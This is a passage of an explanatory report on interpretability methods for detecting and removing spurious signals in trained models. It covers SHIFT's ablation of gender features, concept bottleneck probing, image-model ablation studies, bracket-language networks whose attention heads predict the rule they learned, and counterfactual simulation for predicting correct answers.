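| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
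| SHIFT, head retrained | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier answers "professor" for a man and "nurse" for a woman. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data with the true profession labels, so its accuracy is roughly the best that any classifier could achieve with these activations.

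Before editing, both classifiers sorted people mainly by gender. Removing the chosen features made Pythia's classifier much better at classifying professions and reduced its gender accuracy to little better than chance. After retraining, its profession accuracy matched the oracle's. Gemma's classifier improved less from the removal alone, but it also matched the oracle after retraining.

In Gemma's first result, SHIFT raised profession accuracy on the crossed groups (female professors and male nurses) from about 36% to about 75%, but lowered it on the familiar groups (male professors and female nurses) from over 99% to about 78%. So the edited classifier was much worse at the task it was trained on. We can calculate these figures from the overall profession accuracy p and gender accuracy g, in percent, if the groups are equal in size. An answer that is right about profession is also right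 about gender in the familiar groups but wrong about gender in the crossed ones, so profession accuracy is p + g − 50 on the familiar groups and p − g + 50 on the crossed ones.

### Why retraining did not bring gender back

Retraining helped even though gender still predicted every label in the ambiguous set, because Marks and colleagues retrained only the head and fitted it to activations from the edited network. With most of the gender features fixed at zero, the head had little information about gender to use, but the information about profession was still there. This also suggests that Gemma's drop in accuracy came mostly from a mismatch between the old head and the new activations. If the ablations had destroyed the information about profession, no new head could have reached 95.0%.

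The result is also evidence about how complete the list of features was. Marks and colleagues chose the features for their effect on the old head, so they could have missed gender features that the old head ignored but a new one could use. Gender accuracy after retraining was 52.0% on Pythia and 52.4% on Gemma, so the new heads evidently made little use of any such features. A head trained to predict gender might still have found information about it in the edited networks. Retraining the whole language model, which Marks and colleagues did not do, might also have restored what they removed.

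In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) test feature removal when the dictionary lacks some of the features. They cut each of Pythia's SAEs from 32,768 features to 4,096. After ablation, gender accuracy was still 68.2%, and profession accuracy was 80.5%. After retraining, they were 68.8% and 80.0%. Retraining can therefore repair the head after a successful removal, but it can't make up for gender features that the dictionary never separated out.

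### How much the person's judgement contributed

Removing the same number of random SAE features had almost no effect on either classifier. This is a useful check that ablation by itself doesn't help. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did not include it in the earlier version of their paper, which covered only Pythia. But it is a weak test of the person's judgement. So small an effect suggests that the random features came from the whole dictionary, and 55 features out of half a million are unlikely to include even one that the classifier uses.

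A more demanding control would have removed random features from the list of 67, or the whole list. Removing the whole list is the more important control for Gemma, where the person kept only 3 of the 46 features. Someone who couldn't interpret any of them and removed them all would have made nearly the same edit. On Pythia the person kept 12 features, so there was more judgement to test.

The person's verdicts are also evidence about whether the classifier uses the intended signal. If 43 of its 46 most influential features have nothing to do with the task, an overseer has good reason to distrust it. To judge how strong this evidence is, though, she would need to know how many features a person would reject in a classifier that does use profession. Marks and colleagues had such a classifier, the oracle, but did not report inspecting it in the same way.

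Marks and colleagues compared the person's choices with an automatic selection that could use the balanced set. A comparison method with this kind of unfair advantage is called a *skyline*. The feature skyline removed the features on the list that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set, 55 for Pythia and 43 for Gemma. On Pythia, it did no better than the person on profession accuracy and considerably worse on worst-group accuracy. On Gemma, it beat the person by 4.8 points on profession accuracy and 6.7 on worst-group accuracy. They conclude that the person's choice was optimal or nearly so. The choice was certainly competitive, but the skyline isn't an upper limit, because it ranks features by their contribution to gender accuracy and ignores how useful they are for recognising professions. This is probably why a person could beat it.

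The neuron skyline did much worse. On Gemma, setting the 43 chosen neurons to their average values reduced the worst group's accuracy from 18.2% to 5.6%. The neurons that contributed most to gender accuracy were also useful for predicting profession, so removing them damaged both. Marks and colleagues had planned to run SHIFT on neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron, for example, seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences and to capitalized words.

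Human raters also found the features easier to interpret than neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the features most important to the Pythia classifier an average interpretability score of 81.5, against 36.0 for the most important neurons. Random SAE features scored 52.8, so the features in this task were unusually clear. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and they scored how interpretable a feature seemed to them, which doesn't show that they could name it correctly. A common mistake was to describe a feature by its topic and overlook its grammatical role.

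### Naming the intended signal instead

Concept bottleneck probing, which Marks and colleagues adapted from earlier work on image models, also uses no disambiguating labels. The developer writes down words for the intended signal. There were twenty in this experiment, half of them about nursing and medicine (such as "hospital" and "triage") and half about academic life (such as "tenure" and "dissertation"). Each word has a vector cᵢ, which is the model's activations on that word minus the average over all twenty. A biography with average activations x then becomes a list of twenty numbers,

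zᵢ = cos(x, cᵢ),

which measure how closely its activations point in the direction of each word. A logistic regression trained on the ambiguous set sees only these numbers. It can use gender only to the extent that the twenty similarities carry information about it.

On Gemma, concept bottleneck probing reached 90.2% accuracy on profession, compared with 76.0% for SHIFT without retraining, and its gender accuracy was almost exactly at chance. Retrained SHIFT is a fairer comparison, because both methods fit a new head to restricted inputs. It outperformed concept bottleneck probing by 4.8 points on Gemma, 9.8 on Pythia, and 21.3 on Pythia's worst group. Pythia's vectors for the twenty words probably carried some information about gender, since concept bottleneck probing had 60.1% gender accuracy there.

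A developer who just wants a better classifier should take this alternative seriously. Choosing twenty words takes much less work than obtaining a set of SAEs and spending an afternoon reading features, and it produced most of the improvement. But the method replaces the original classifier without revealing what it was doing, so it doesn't help an overseer decide whether a given classifier can be trusted. It also requires describing the intended signal in words whose vectors differ from those of the unintended one. That is easy for "hospital" and "tenure" but might be impossible when the intended signal is what is true and the unintended one is what people believe.

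### The text used to name the features

One reader of Marks's proposal doubted that SHIFT solves the hard version of the problem, in which the overseer has no task inputs on which the rival rules disagree. The SAEs for Pythia learned their directions from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and people named the features by looking at passages from a similar corpus. Such text mentions plenty of male nurses and plenty of women who aren't nurses. The reader argued that it therefore covers nearly everything the ambiguous biographies leave out, and that SHIFT solves something closer to the relaxed version of the problem.

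Marks and colleagues acknowledge that they used additional unlabelled text, but stress that it included no further examples from the classification task, labelled or unlabelled. The hard version allows this, so the dispute is about whether the general text was essential. Marks strongly expects that a person could have recognised the pronoun features without it, but he did not report an experiment.

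The person judging these features is probably right about most of them. A whole biography may not separate gender from profession, but an SAE works on the activations at each word separately. If a feature is active on "she" but not on "RN" in a female nurse's biography, the person can identify it as a gender feature without seeing any male nurses. The person can also check which words a feature makes more likely. A feature that promotes "née" is about women, wherever it is active.

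His reply covers the naming of features but not the training of the dictionary. An SAE trained only on the ambiguous biographies could probably separate pronouns from job titles for the same reason. It would have more trouble with features that depend on the whole biography, such as the feature for women's biographies, which promoted "husband", because every woman's biography in these data is also a nurse's. The argument from separate words also fails for any two signals that are properties of a whole statement and are not marked by separate words.

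### An easy signal and a known answer

Marks and colleagues could report success only because they had the balanced set, with its labels for profession. A developer who uses SHIFT because no such data exist won't know whether she has removed too few features or too many. If she had edited the Gemma classifier with only the ambiguous data, she would have seen its accuracy drop from over 99% to about 78%, and she couldn't have told from that drop whether the classifier had stopped relying on gender or had simply been damaged. Retraining would have restored the accuracy, but the original classifier was also highly accurate on these data, so the restored accuracy wouldn't have shown whether the edit had worked.

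The people who labeled the features had also built the data set, so they knew that gender was the unintended signal. SHIFT doesn't formally require this knowledge, and Marks and colleagues present that as one of its strengths. But it would help with doubtful cases. For example, a feature for words about caring might help make a biography sound like a nurse's, or it might reflect a stereotype about women. Marks and colleagues note that different people may label the same feature differently, and that the labels may depend on the task.

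Few of the features seem to have been hard to judge, since many detected gendered pronouns or names. Marks himself calls the interpretation trivial in this case.

### Other units and other ways of choosing them

The idea behind SHIFT came from work on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits CLIP's representation of an image into contributions from its *attention heads*, units that combine information from different parts of the image. An algorithm called TextSpan then describes each head with a short list of phrases that fit its output. On Waterbirds, where the background predicts the type of bird, setting the contributions of heads associated with particular properties to zero weakened the link between the background and CLIP's answer.

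*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) ablates components in six image models, again using text to interpret the components. On CLIP, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.6% for water birds on land and from 53.4% to 74.4% for land birds on water, but fell by about ten points for birds on their usual backgrounds. On DINOv2, accuracy for the worst group was already 96.7% and rose only to 97.8%.

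An attention head is a coarse unit, and the phrase describing it may be ambiguous. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) reports that some of CLIP's internal states encode the association between a background and a type of bird, rather than the background alone. TextSpan's phrases do not make clear which of these a head encodes. The difference matters to a user who also wants the model to recognise "a landbird on ocean". Removing the association would help with that task, but removing the model's information about backgrounds would make it impossible.

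Several later studies remove finer units but choose them with labels for the unintended signal. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, divide the training images into a set A that shows the unintended signal and a set B that does not. They then remove every SAE feature j for which

average of fⱼ on A > average of fⱼ on B + τ.

They chose the cut-off τ by comparing overall and worst-group accuracy on validation data across many values. When CLIP classified the gender of celebrities and blond hair was the unintended signal, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% at the best layers. On Waterbirds it rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%. When they accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups, worst-group accuracy reached 86.7% on the celebrity task and 36.6% on Waterbirds. These gains are modest given that the method uses labels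 showing which images contain the unintended signal, so the problem was probably the features rather than the choice among them.

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, used outlines of the bird in every training image to find neurons that depended mostly on the bird, then trained a linear classifier on those neurons alone. With the image model ResNet-50, keeping the best 100 of 2,048 neurons raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.2% to 67.7%. On DINOv2, the same approach made the classifier worse, apparently because individual neurons mixed information about the bird and the background. They then trained a linear autoencoder with labels for both bird and background, so that each would have its own part of the representation. On ResNet-50, using only the bird part gave 78.7% worst-group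 accuracy, and keeping just its 20 main directions gave 81.7%, close to the 82.9% of classifiers trained on balanced images. So even someone who knows which signal to remove may first need to find new units that separate it from the signal she wants to keep.

Muhamed and colleagues returned to the task of classifying professors and nurses, using SAEs trained further on text from the Pile that resembled five of the biographies, so that the SAEs would learn rarer features of that subject. Instead of having a person judge the features, they used the automatic selection from the feature skyline, which needs gender labels on the balanced set. They tuned the number of features to remove for profession accuracy on development data. Worst-group accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary SAEs, but after retraining the difference was only half a point.

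It may be wrong to credit the 12.5-point gain to the dictionary alone. The figures for the ordinary SAEs match, to the first decimal place, those that Marks and colleagues obtained when a person chose the features. When Marks and colleagues selected features automatically, they reached only 62.9% on the worst group. If Muhamed and colleagues took the baseline from the earlier paper, their comparison changes both the dictionary and the way of choosing features.

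*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) introduces PRUSC, which selects a smaller network inside the original one without a person's judgment or labels for the unintended signal. PRUSC first groups training images by the similarity of their activations, assuming that images with the same unintended signal lie close together. It then searches for a smaller network in which images of the same class are close together even if they came from different groups. The paper reports better worst-group accuracy than other methods without such labels on three image data sets. But these methods are meant for data in which the unintended signal predicts the class in most cases but not all. The exceptions have class labels, so they are labelled disambiguating data even if nobody has marked them as exceptions. If there were no exceptions, for example because every professor in the data was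 a man, PRUSC would have no images of female professors to bring closer to those of male professors.

| Study | What it removes | How it chooses | Labels used for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues | CLIP attention heads | a person reads phrases that describe each head | none for the unintended signal |
| *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* | components of six image models | text descriptions of the components | none (zero-shot) |
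| Marks and colleagues, SHIFT | SAE features in language models | a person reads passages and promoted words | none for the features; balanced data for Gemma's layer |
| Marks and colleagues, feature skyline | SAE features in language models | contribution to gender accuracy | gender labels on balanced data |
| Muhamed and colleagues | features of specialised SAEs | contribution to gender accuracy | gender labels on balanced data; profession labels to set the number |
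| Joseph and colleagues | SAE features in CLIP | difference in average activation | labels for hair colour or background; group results to set the cut-off |
| Darbinyan and colleagues | neurons, or parts of a learned representation | dependence on the bird, or a trained autoencoder | outlines of the birds, or background labels |
| Le and colleagues | connections in an image model | groups of similar activations | class labels, on data with some exceptions |

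Only the first three rows directly test whether the intended signal can be chosen from internals without labels for the unintended one. The skyline and the studies by Muhamed, Joseph and Darbinyan test whether a network can lose one signal without losing the other when the experimenter already knows which is which. SHIFT depends on this separation being possible, but a developer who had labels for the unintended signal could also use them to test the classifier's behaviour directly.

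More recent work has automated the procedure, still using the example of gender and profession. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a benchmark adapted from SHIFT to compare ways of training SAEs, and reports that its own method beats the standard one on Pythia-160M at every sparsity level tested. The benchmark measures how cleanly an SAE separates gender from profession. A high score is encouraging for pairs like this, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a person could choose correctly between concepts whose features look alike.

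## Predicting which rule a model learned across many trained models

Marks and colleagues did not report inspecting a classifier that had learned the right rule to compare with the ones they edited. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for a much simpler task in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small networks on data that fit two different rules and checked which rule each network applied to new inputs. They then tested whether they could have predicted the rule from the network's activations on inputs like the training data. An overseer can estimate the likelihood ratio they need by counting how often an internal pattern occurs in networks that apply each rule.

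### Two rules for strings of brackets

The networks read strings of up to 40 brackets and answer True or False. Let d(j), the *depth* at position j, be the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets among the first j. For a string of n brackets, the two rules are:

- counting rule: True if d(n) = 0, otherwise False;
- nesting rule: True if d(n) = 0 and d(j) ≥ 0 for every j from 1 to n, otherwise False.

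A string satisfies the counting rule if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. It satisfies the nesting rule if, in addition, each closing bracket matches an earlier opening one, as in algebra. The last column of the table shows a third rule, which Li and colleagues had not planned for.

| String | Depths | Like the training data? | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
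| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | yes | True | True | True |
|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | yes | False | False | True |
| )))( | −1, −2, −3, −2 | yes | False | False | False |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | no | True | False | True |
| )(() | −1, 0, 1, 0 | no | True | False | False |

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. Li and colleagues tested the networks out of distribution on 1,000 strings that satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule. A network accepts all of these strings if it follows the counting rule and rejects them all if it follows the nesting rule.

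The networks were small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with one to three layers and at most about 153,000 parameters. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads per layer and the strength of *weight decay*, a training penalty on large weights. For each combination, they trained 15 networks with different starting weights and orders of the training data. Every network was right on at least 99% of held-out strings of the same kind as the training strings.

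### A leftover rule that shows only on new inputs

The networks formed three clusters on the disputed strings. The first followed the counting rule, and 66 of the 270 networks accepted every disputed string. The second leaned towards the nesting rule but usually followed it imperfectly. Of the 270 networks, 28 rejected at least 90% of the disputed strings, and only three of those rejected all of them. The third cluster contained 18 networks that made nearly identical judgements, answering True if a string began with an opening bracket and False otherwise. About 55% of the disputed strings begin with a closing bracket, so these networks rejected about that share.

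Training settings strongly affected which rule a network learned. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, two-layer networks usually leaned towards it, and three-layer networks varied widely. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks further towards nesting but the others towards counting. Even with the same settings, networks that differed only in their starting weights, or only in the order of their training data, could differ by more than 90 percentage points in the share of disputed strings they rejected. The settings therefore aren't always enough to predict which rule a network learned.

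The first-symbol rule is odd because it mislabels about half of the False strings in the training data, so a network that relied on it there would score about 75%. These 18 networks must classify familiar strings in some other way that doesn't determine their answers on disputed strings.

Li and colleagues think the first-symbol rule comes from a *vestigial* circuit, one that the network learned early in training and later suppressed on familiar strings without removing it. The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* had already raised the possibility of such leftovers, since models are simpler early in training. All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a technique that tends to remove circuits that no longer help. Many other one-layer networks also seemed to pass through a first-symbol phase before settling on the counting rule. The evidence is indirect, because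 Li and colleagues inferred the circuit from the networks' behaviour instead of locating it in the weights. They could also check individual judgements at only five points in each training run.

If they are right, an overseer with a reliable way to choose between counting and nesting could still go wrong, because neither option would be correct. Ablation on ambiguous data probably wouldn't alert her, since the leftover circuit has no detectable effect on the answers there. Asking which rule such a network learned would also be misleading, because it uses one procedure for familiar strings and another for strings on which the two rules disagree.

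### Attention heads that track violations

At each position in a string, an attention head gives a weight to every token up to that point. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each token. The networks give their answer at an end-of-string marker, so Li and colleagues looked at the weight a(j) that each head gives to bracket j from that marker.

A bracket is a *violation* if its depth is below zero, because the string has then closed more brackets than it has opened. In the string)( only the third bracket is a violation. A head tracks violations on a given string if there is some threshold t > 0 for which

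a(j) ≥ t exactly when d(j) < 0, for every j from 1 to n,

or for which a(j) ≥ t exactly when d(j) ≥ 0. In both cases the weights separate the violations perfectly from the other brackets. Li and colleagues call a head *hierarchical* if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets. Plenty of False strings in the training data are of this kind, such as)), so an overseer can find hierarchical heads without any disputed strings.

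Before seeing any results, we would expect such heads to support the nesting hypothesis. The counting rule depends only on the final depth, so a network following it doesn't need to mark where the depth fell below zero.

### How well the heads predict the rule

No hierarchical head appeared in the first layer of any network, so the one-layer networks had none. Li and colleagues treated a network as following the nesting rule if it rejected more than half of the disputed strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule, and 68% of those that followed the rule had a hierarchical head.

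The 96% partly reflects how common the nesting rule was in this population. If half of the networks followed it, a hierarchical head was 24 times as likely in those networks as in the rest. If 70% followed it, the ratio was only about 10. Either ratio would make a head strong evidence for the nesting rule. The absence of a head is much weaker evidence. About a third of the nesting networks had none, so its absence shifts the odds towards the other rule by a factor of about three on either assumption. Li and colleagues note that a network can also match brackets with nearly uniform attention, which may be why some nesting networks had no detectable head.

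The heads might have provided only information that an overseer could have guessed from the training settings. To check this, Li and colleagues compared three predictors on networks held out from the fitting. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen other network. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Random held-out networks | Networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
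|---|---|---|
| has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| five statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings alone predicted best when the predictors had seen other networks with the same settings. For unfamiliar combinations, the settings were almost useless, but the heads were still informative. The head predictor's score fell from 0.85 to 0.73, probably because the random sets include one-layer networks, which never have these heads and never learn the nesting rule, so they are easy to rank. The heads probably didn't become less reliable, since the head predictor is a fixed definition with almost nothing to fit. The second test compares networks with the same depth and weight decay, so it better measures what looking inside adds.

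The second row of the table suggests that predicting a model's rule doesn't require understanding the model. The five statistics, which include the largest attention weight and the total weight on the last tenth of the string, predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, although none of them measures depth or violations. With 150 networks whose behaviour is known, an algorithm can find useful internal evidence that nobody has interpreted. Interpretation did have the advantage of yielding a good predictor before anyone had fitted anything.

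### Predictive heads that work against the rule

Li and colleagues next tested whether the heads help produce the behaviour they predict. They replaced the attention weights in every head with equal weights on all tokens up to the current one. This ablation removes the influence of the attention patterns but leaves the other components in place.

The effect of ablation depended on which of two kinds of hierarchical head a network had. A *violation-detecting* head always gives more weight to violations. A *sign-matching* head does so only if the string ends at a negative depth, and otherwise gives more weight to the other brackets. Ablation reduced the share of disputed strings rejected by networks with violation-detecting heads, so attention had been supporting the nesting rule in those networks, but it increased the share rejected by networks with sign-matching heads. Both kinds of head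 were about equally good evidence that a network followed the nesting rule, even though sign-matching heads made networks follow it less well.

Two things can occur together because of how they arise, whatever effect one has on the other. For example, a chest drain on an X-ray is good evidence that the patient has had a collapsed lung, although doctors insert it to reverse the collapse. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Weight decay made these heads more common, so Li and colleagues don't think they are leftovers like the first-symbol circuit.

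When every head is ablated at once, an effect of other heads in the same networks could be mistaken for an effect of the sign-matching heads. But ablating one head at a time gave a weaker version of the same result, as did replacing the attention weights with their averages.

A more serious qualification is that the contrast between the two kinds of head appears when Li and colleagues sort them by their behaviour on the disputed strings, which an overseer may not have. Of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings, 25% became violation-detecting on disputed ones. When Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either kind tended to weaken the nesting rule. So the heads shown to suppress the rule are not quite the ones an overseer would have picked out in advance. They still show that a unit can be good evidence for a rule without helping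 to implement it.

The ablations also showed that causal tests can mislead when run only on familiar strings. On those strings, flattening all the attention weights lowered accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points on average, and this drop correlated only weakly with the effect on disputed strings (ρ = 0.24). An overseer who ran the test on ambiguous data would conclude that attention patterns hardly matter, and would be wrong about the disputed strings. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. SHIFT selects features by their estimated effect on ambiguous data, so it could miss units for the same reason, although it measures changes in the loss and can therefore detect effects too small to change an answer.

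*Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper on the bracket task, challenged the idea that interventions are the only sound basis for explaining a model. Li and colleagues compare their approach to twin studies in genetics, which use natural variation between individuals. Editing a single gene may be less informative because it can disrupt unrelated processes. Li and colleagues also hold that an interpretation need not identify a real mechanism if it leads to correct predictions.

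### Networks that form questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study on 79 language models of about 19 million parameters, trained to turn statements into questions. The training sentences fit two rules. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause. Both rules turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" But for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule moves "doesn't" and the second correctly moves "does". The 79 models differ essentially only in their random seeds, so their training settings can't predict which rule each one follows.

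The predictor was again a type of attention head. Li and colleagues looked in the first three layers for a head that gives the main clause's auxiliary more than 20% of its attention on at least 80% of the familiar sentences. They found such a head in 59 of the 79 models. Of these models, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and 85% of all the models that followed this rule had such a head.

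These percentages are weak evidence that the head predicts which rule a model learned. They imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the main-clause rule, so always predicting that rule would be right 67% of the time without inspecting any model's internals. They also imply that about 14 of the other 26 models had the head, which makes the head only about 1.6 times as likely in a model that followed the main-clause rule as in one that did not. The head was a somewhat better predictor when Li and colleagues defined the target group by clusters in the models' behaviour, with an AUROC of 0.76.

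The test used to identify the hierarchical head probably explains much of this weakness. In every familiar sentence, the main clause's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that always attends to the first auxiliary passes as easily as one that attends to the main clause's auxiliary. In the bracket task, familiar strings separate violations from other brackets, so the definition of a hierarchical head is less ambiguous.

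*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty with a hypothetical neuron that makes a translation model choose the Spanish masculine "el". If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron could represent either "male" or "doctor", and the second may indicate an unwanted bias.

Studying many models partly avoids this problem, because researchers can count how often a head occurs with each rule without naming the head correctly. The main-clause head's name was ambiguous, but the count still showed that the head carried some information about the rule, and roughly how much.

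Ablating these heads changed the models' use of the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, and the models still performed perfectly on familiar sentences. The heads seem neither to support the rule nor to suppress it. Li and colleagues therefore present the suppression in the bracket networks as proof that suppression can happen, and they don't claim that it is typical.

### Features with a causal role

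Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tried to predict which of a model's answers were correct, working mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Features with a causal role in producing the answer held up best as predictors when the prompts changed.

Huang and colleagues' methods start from an algorithm that earlier research had found in the model. In one task, the model names the country a city is in, and the algorithm computes the country as an intermediate variable before giving the answer. Huang and colleagues look for a few directions in the activations that encode this variable. They run interchange interventions between prompts that the model answers correctly, and adjust the directions until swapping the activations along them changes the answer as the algorithm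 predicts.

*Counterfactual simulation* then uses these directions to assess the answer to a new prompt. Suppose the model answers "Japan". The experimenters copy the country part of the activations from this run into runs on k other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. The score is the share of runs in which the model now gives the expected answer:

score = (1/k) × Σᵢ 1[answer of run i after the copy = answer expected from the copied value].

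The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the copy reliably carries "Japan" with it, the model probably reached the answer in its usual way, and the answer is probably right. If it doesn't, the answer may have come from something else in the prompt.

*Value probing* is cheaper because it doesn't need the k extra runs. The experimenters train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the same directions, again using only prompts that the model answers correctly. The score for a new prompt is the probability that this classifier gives to the most likely value:

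score = maxᵥ P(V = v | activations).

A low score means the activations don't clearly represent any one value, which may indicate that the model is about to make a mistake.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with ordinary probes, which learn from examples of right and wrong answers. They tested five tasks and changed the prompts for each in two ways that left the problem the same. The table shows results for three of the tasks, first on familiar prompts and then on changed ones. The scores are AUROC, which here measures how well a method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

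| Method | Is a price within a range? (new currency symbol) | Which name appears only once? (Chinese names) | Which country is the city in? (examples from Suriname) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.796 → 0.693 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.895 → 0.858 |
| Probe on the causal variable | 0.955 → 0.693 | 0.914 → 0.806 | 0.895 → 0.917 |
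| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 → 0.856 | 0.999 → 0.997 | 0.908 → 0.931 |
| Value probing | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.603 → 0.652 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Performance on familiar prompts is a poor guide to performance on changed ones. In the price task, the probe at the last token did better than counterfactual simulation on familiar prompts, but lost most of its predictive power when the currency symbol changed.

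Many features predicted correctness on familiar prompts, and the few that still did so on changed prompts coincided with those that had causal effects. But causal features did not always predict best, and the way a feature was used also mattered. In the first two tasks, an ordinary probe on the causal variable did much worse than counterfactual simulation on the same variable. Value probing also uses the causal variable, and with Chinese names it did no better than a probe at the last token. Huang and colleagues also found early-layer activations that had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these easily whether or not it answers correctly.

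### Whether the two results conflict

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably indicate its behaviour. As a general law, this is hard to reconcile with the question-forming models, where a head with no measurable effect was still weakly associated with the rule. The sign-matching heads are a less direct counterexample because they do affect the answer, but in the wrong direction.

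The measurements themselves don't conflict, because the two studies make different comparisons. Li and colleagues compare many models to predict which rule each will follow, while Huang and colleagues compare many answers from one model to predict which are correct. A side effect of learning a rule can distinguish models that learned it from models that didn't. But within a single model, the same side effect may be present whether an answer is right or wrong, in which case it can't help rank answers. Ranking them requires something that varies with whether each computation succeeds, and an intermediate step of the computation is a natural candidate.

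The two methods also give the predictor different information. Li and colleagues examine a model only on familiar inputs and predict its behaviour on inputs it hasn't received, which resembles the hard version of Marks's problem. Huang and colleagues examine the model's activations on the changed prompt, so their method needs the new input, as in the relaxed version.

Counterfactual simulation would also not be enough for an overseer to choose between two signals. It detects departures from the model's normal route to a correct answer, so, like ARC's proposal, it would not flag a classifier that has always relied on the word HAPPY. On ambiguous images, a variable for "happy according to the word" and one for "happy according to the face" have the same value, so both rules predict the same effect from copying either variable between runs.

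### What a population costs and whether it scales

Li and colleagues determined which rule each network followed by testing it on disputed inputs. They didn't need to know the correct answers, but they did need the inputs. An overseer who had such inputs could test the model she was worried about directly, without inspecting its internals. The method is therefore useful to her only if she can estimate the ratio on models she can test and apply it to one she can't.

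The bracket networks offer some support for this, since the heads still predicted the rule for unfamiliar combinations of depth and weight decay. But these were all small networks trained on the same task and data, and Li and colleagues had to define a new type of head for the question-forming models. An indicator that is only a side effect of learning a rule may also be less reliable than one that helps implement it, because a change in training could remove the side effect and leave the rule intact.

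Almost no one can train hundreds of large language models from scratch. Li and colleagues also expect that random variation may matter less in larger models and that individual heads may play a less distinct role. If every training run produced the same rule, no model would have the other one, so nobody could estimate how often the indicator occurs with it. A developer could instead fine-tune many copies of one pretrained model and give some of them data that separate the rules. This would take much less compute, but the copies trained on that data might implement the rules differently from the model she wants to judge.

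The methods of Huang and colleagues already work on a model of practical size and don't require a population of trained models. On the country task, they also tested a model with 13 billion parameters. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 on familiar prompts, while the model's confidence scored at most 0.649. They didn't test a model with 70 billion parameters because of the compute required. A larger difficulty is that someone must first know an algorithm for the task. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, the only structure they could use was the multiple-choice format, and their method did no better than the model's confidence on familiar prompts.

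A more recent experiment on language models is less encouraging. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected responses from language models and tested explanations of them by editing the prompts. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript. This task differs from choosing between two known rules, and the result does not rule out a specific indicator as good as the hierarchical heads. But Li and colleagues had a precise idea of what to look for because they had designed both rules. The agents lacked such an idea, and general tools for reading activations did not make up for it.

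## Blind tests with planted signals

The people who judged SAE features for SHIFT knew the unintended signal in advance, so their experiment couldn't measure how often an inspector would miss an unfamiliar signal or wrongly flag a classifier that doesn't rely on an unintended signal. A blind test can measure both. The experimenters plant an unintended signal in the training data of some models but not others, and an inspector who doesn't know the answer has to work out which models rely on it.

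### A tag, a stripe and a blur

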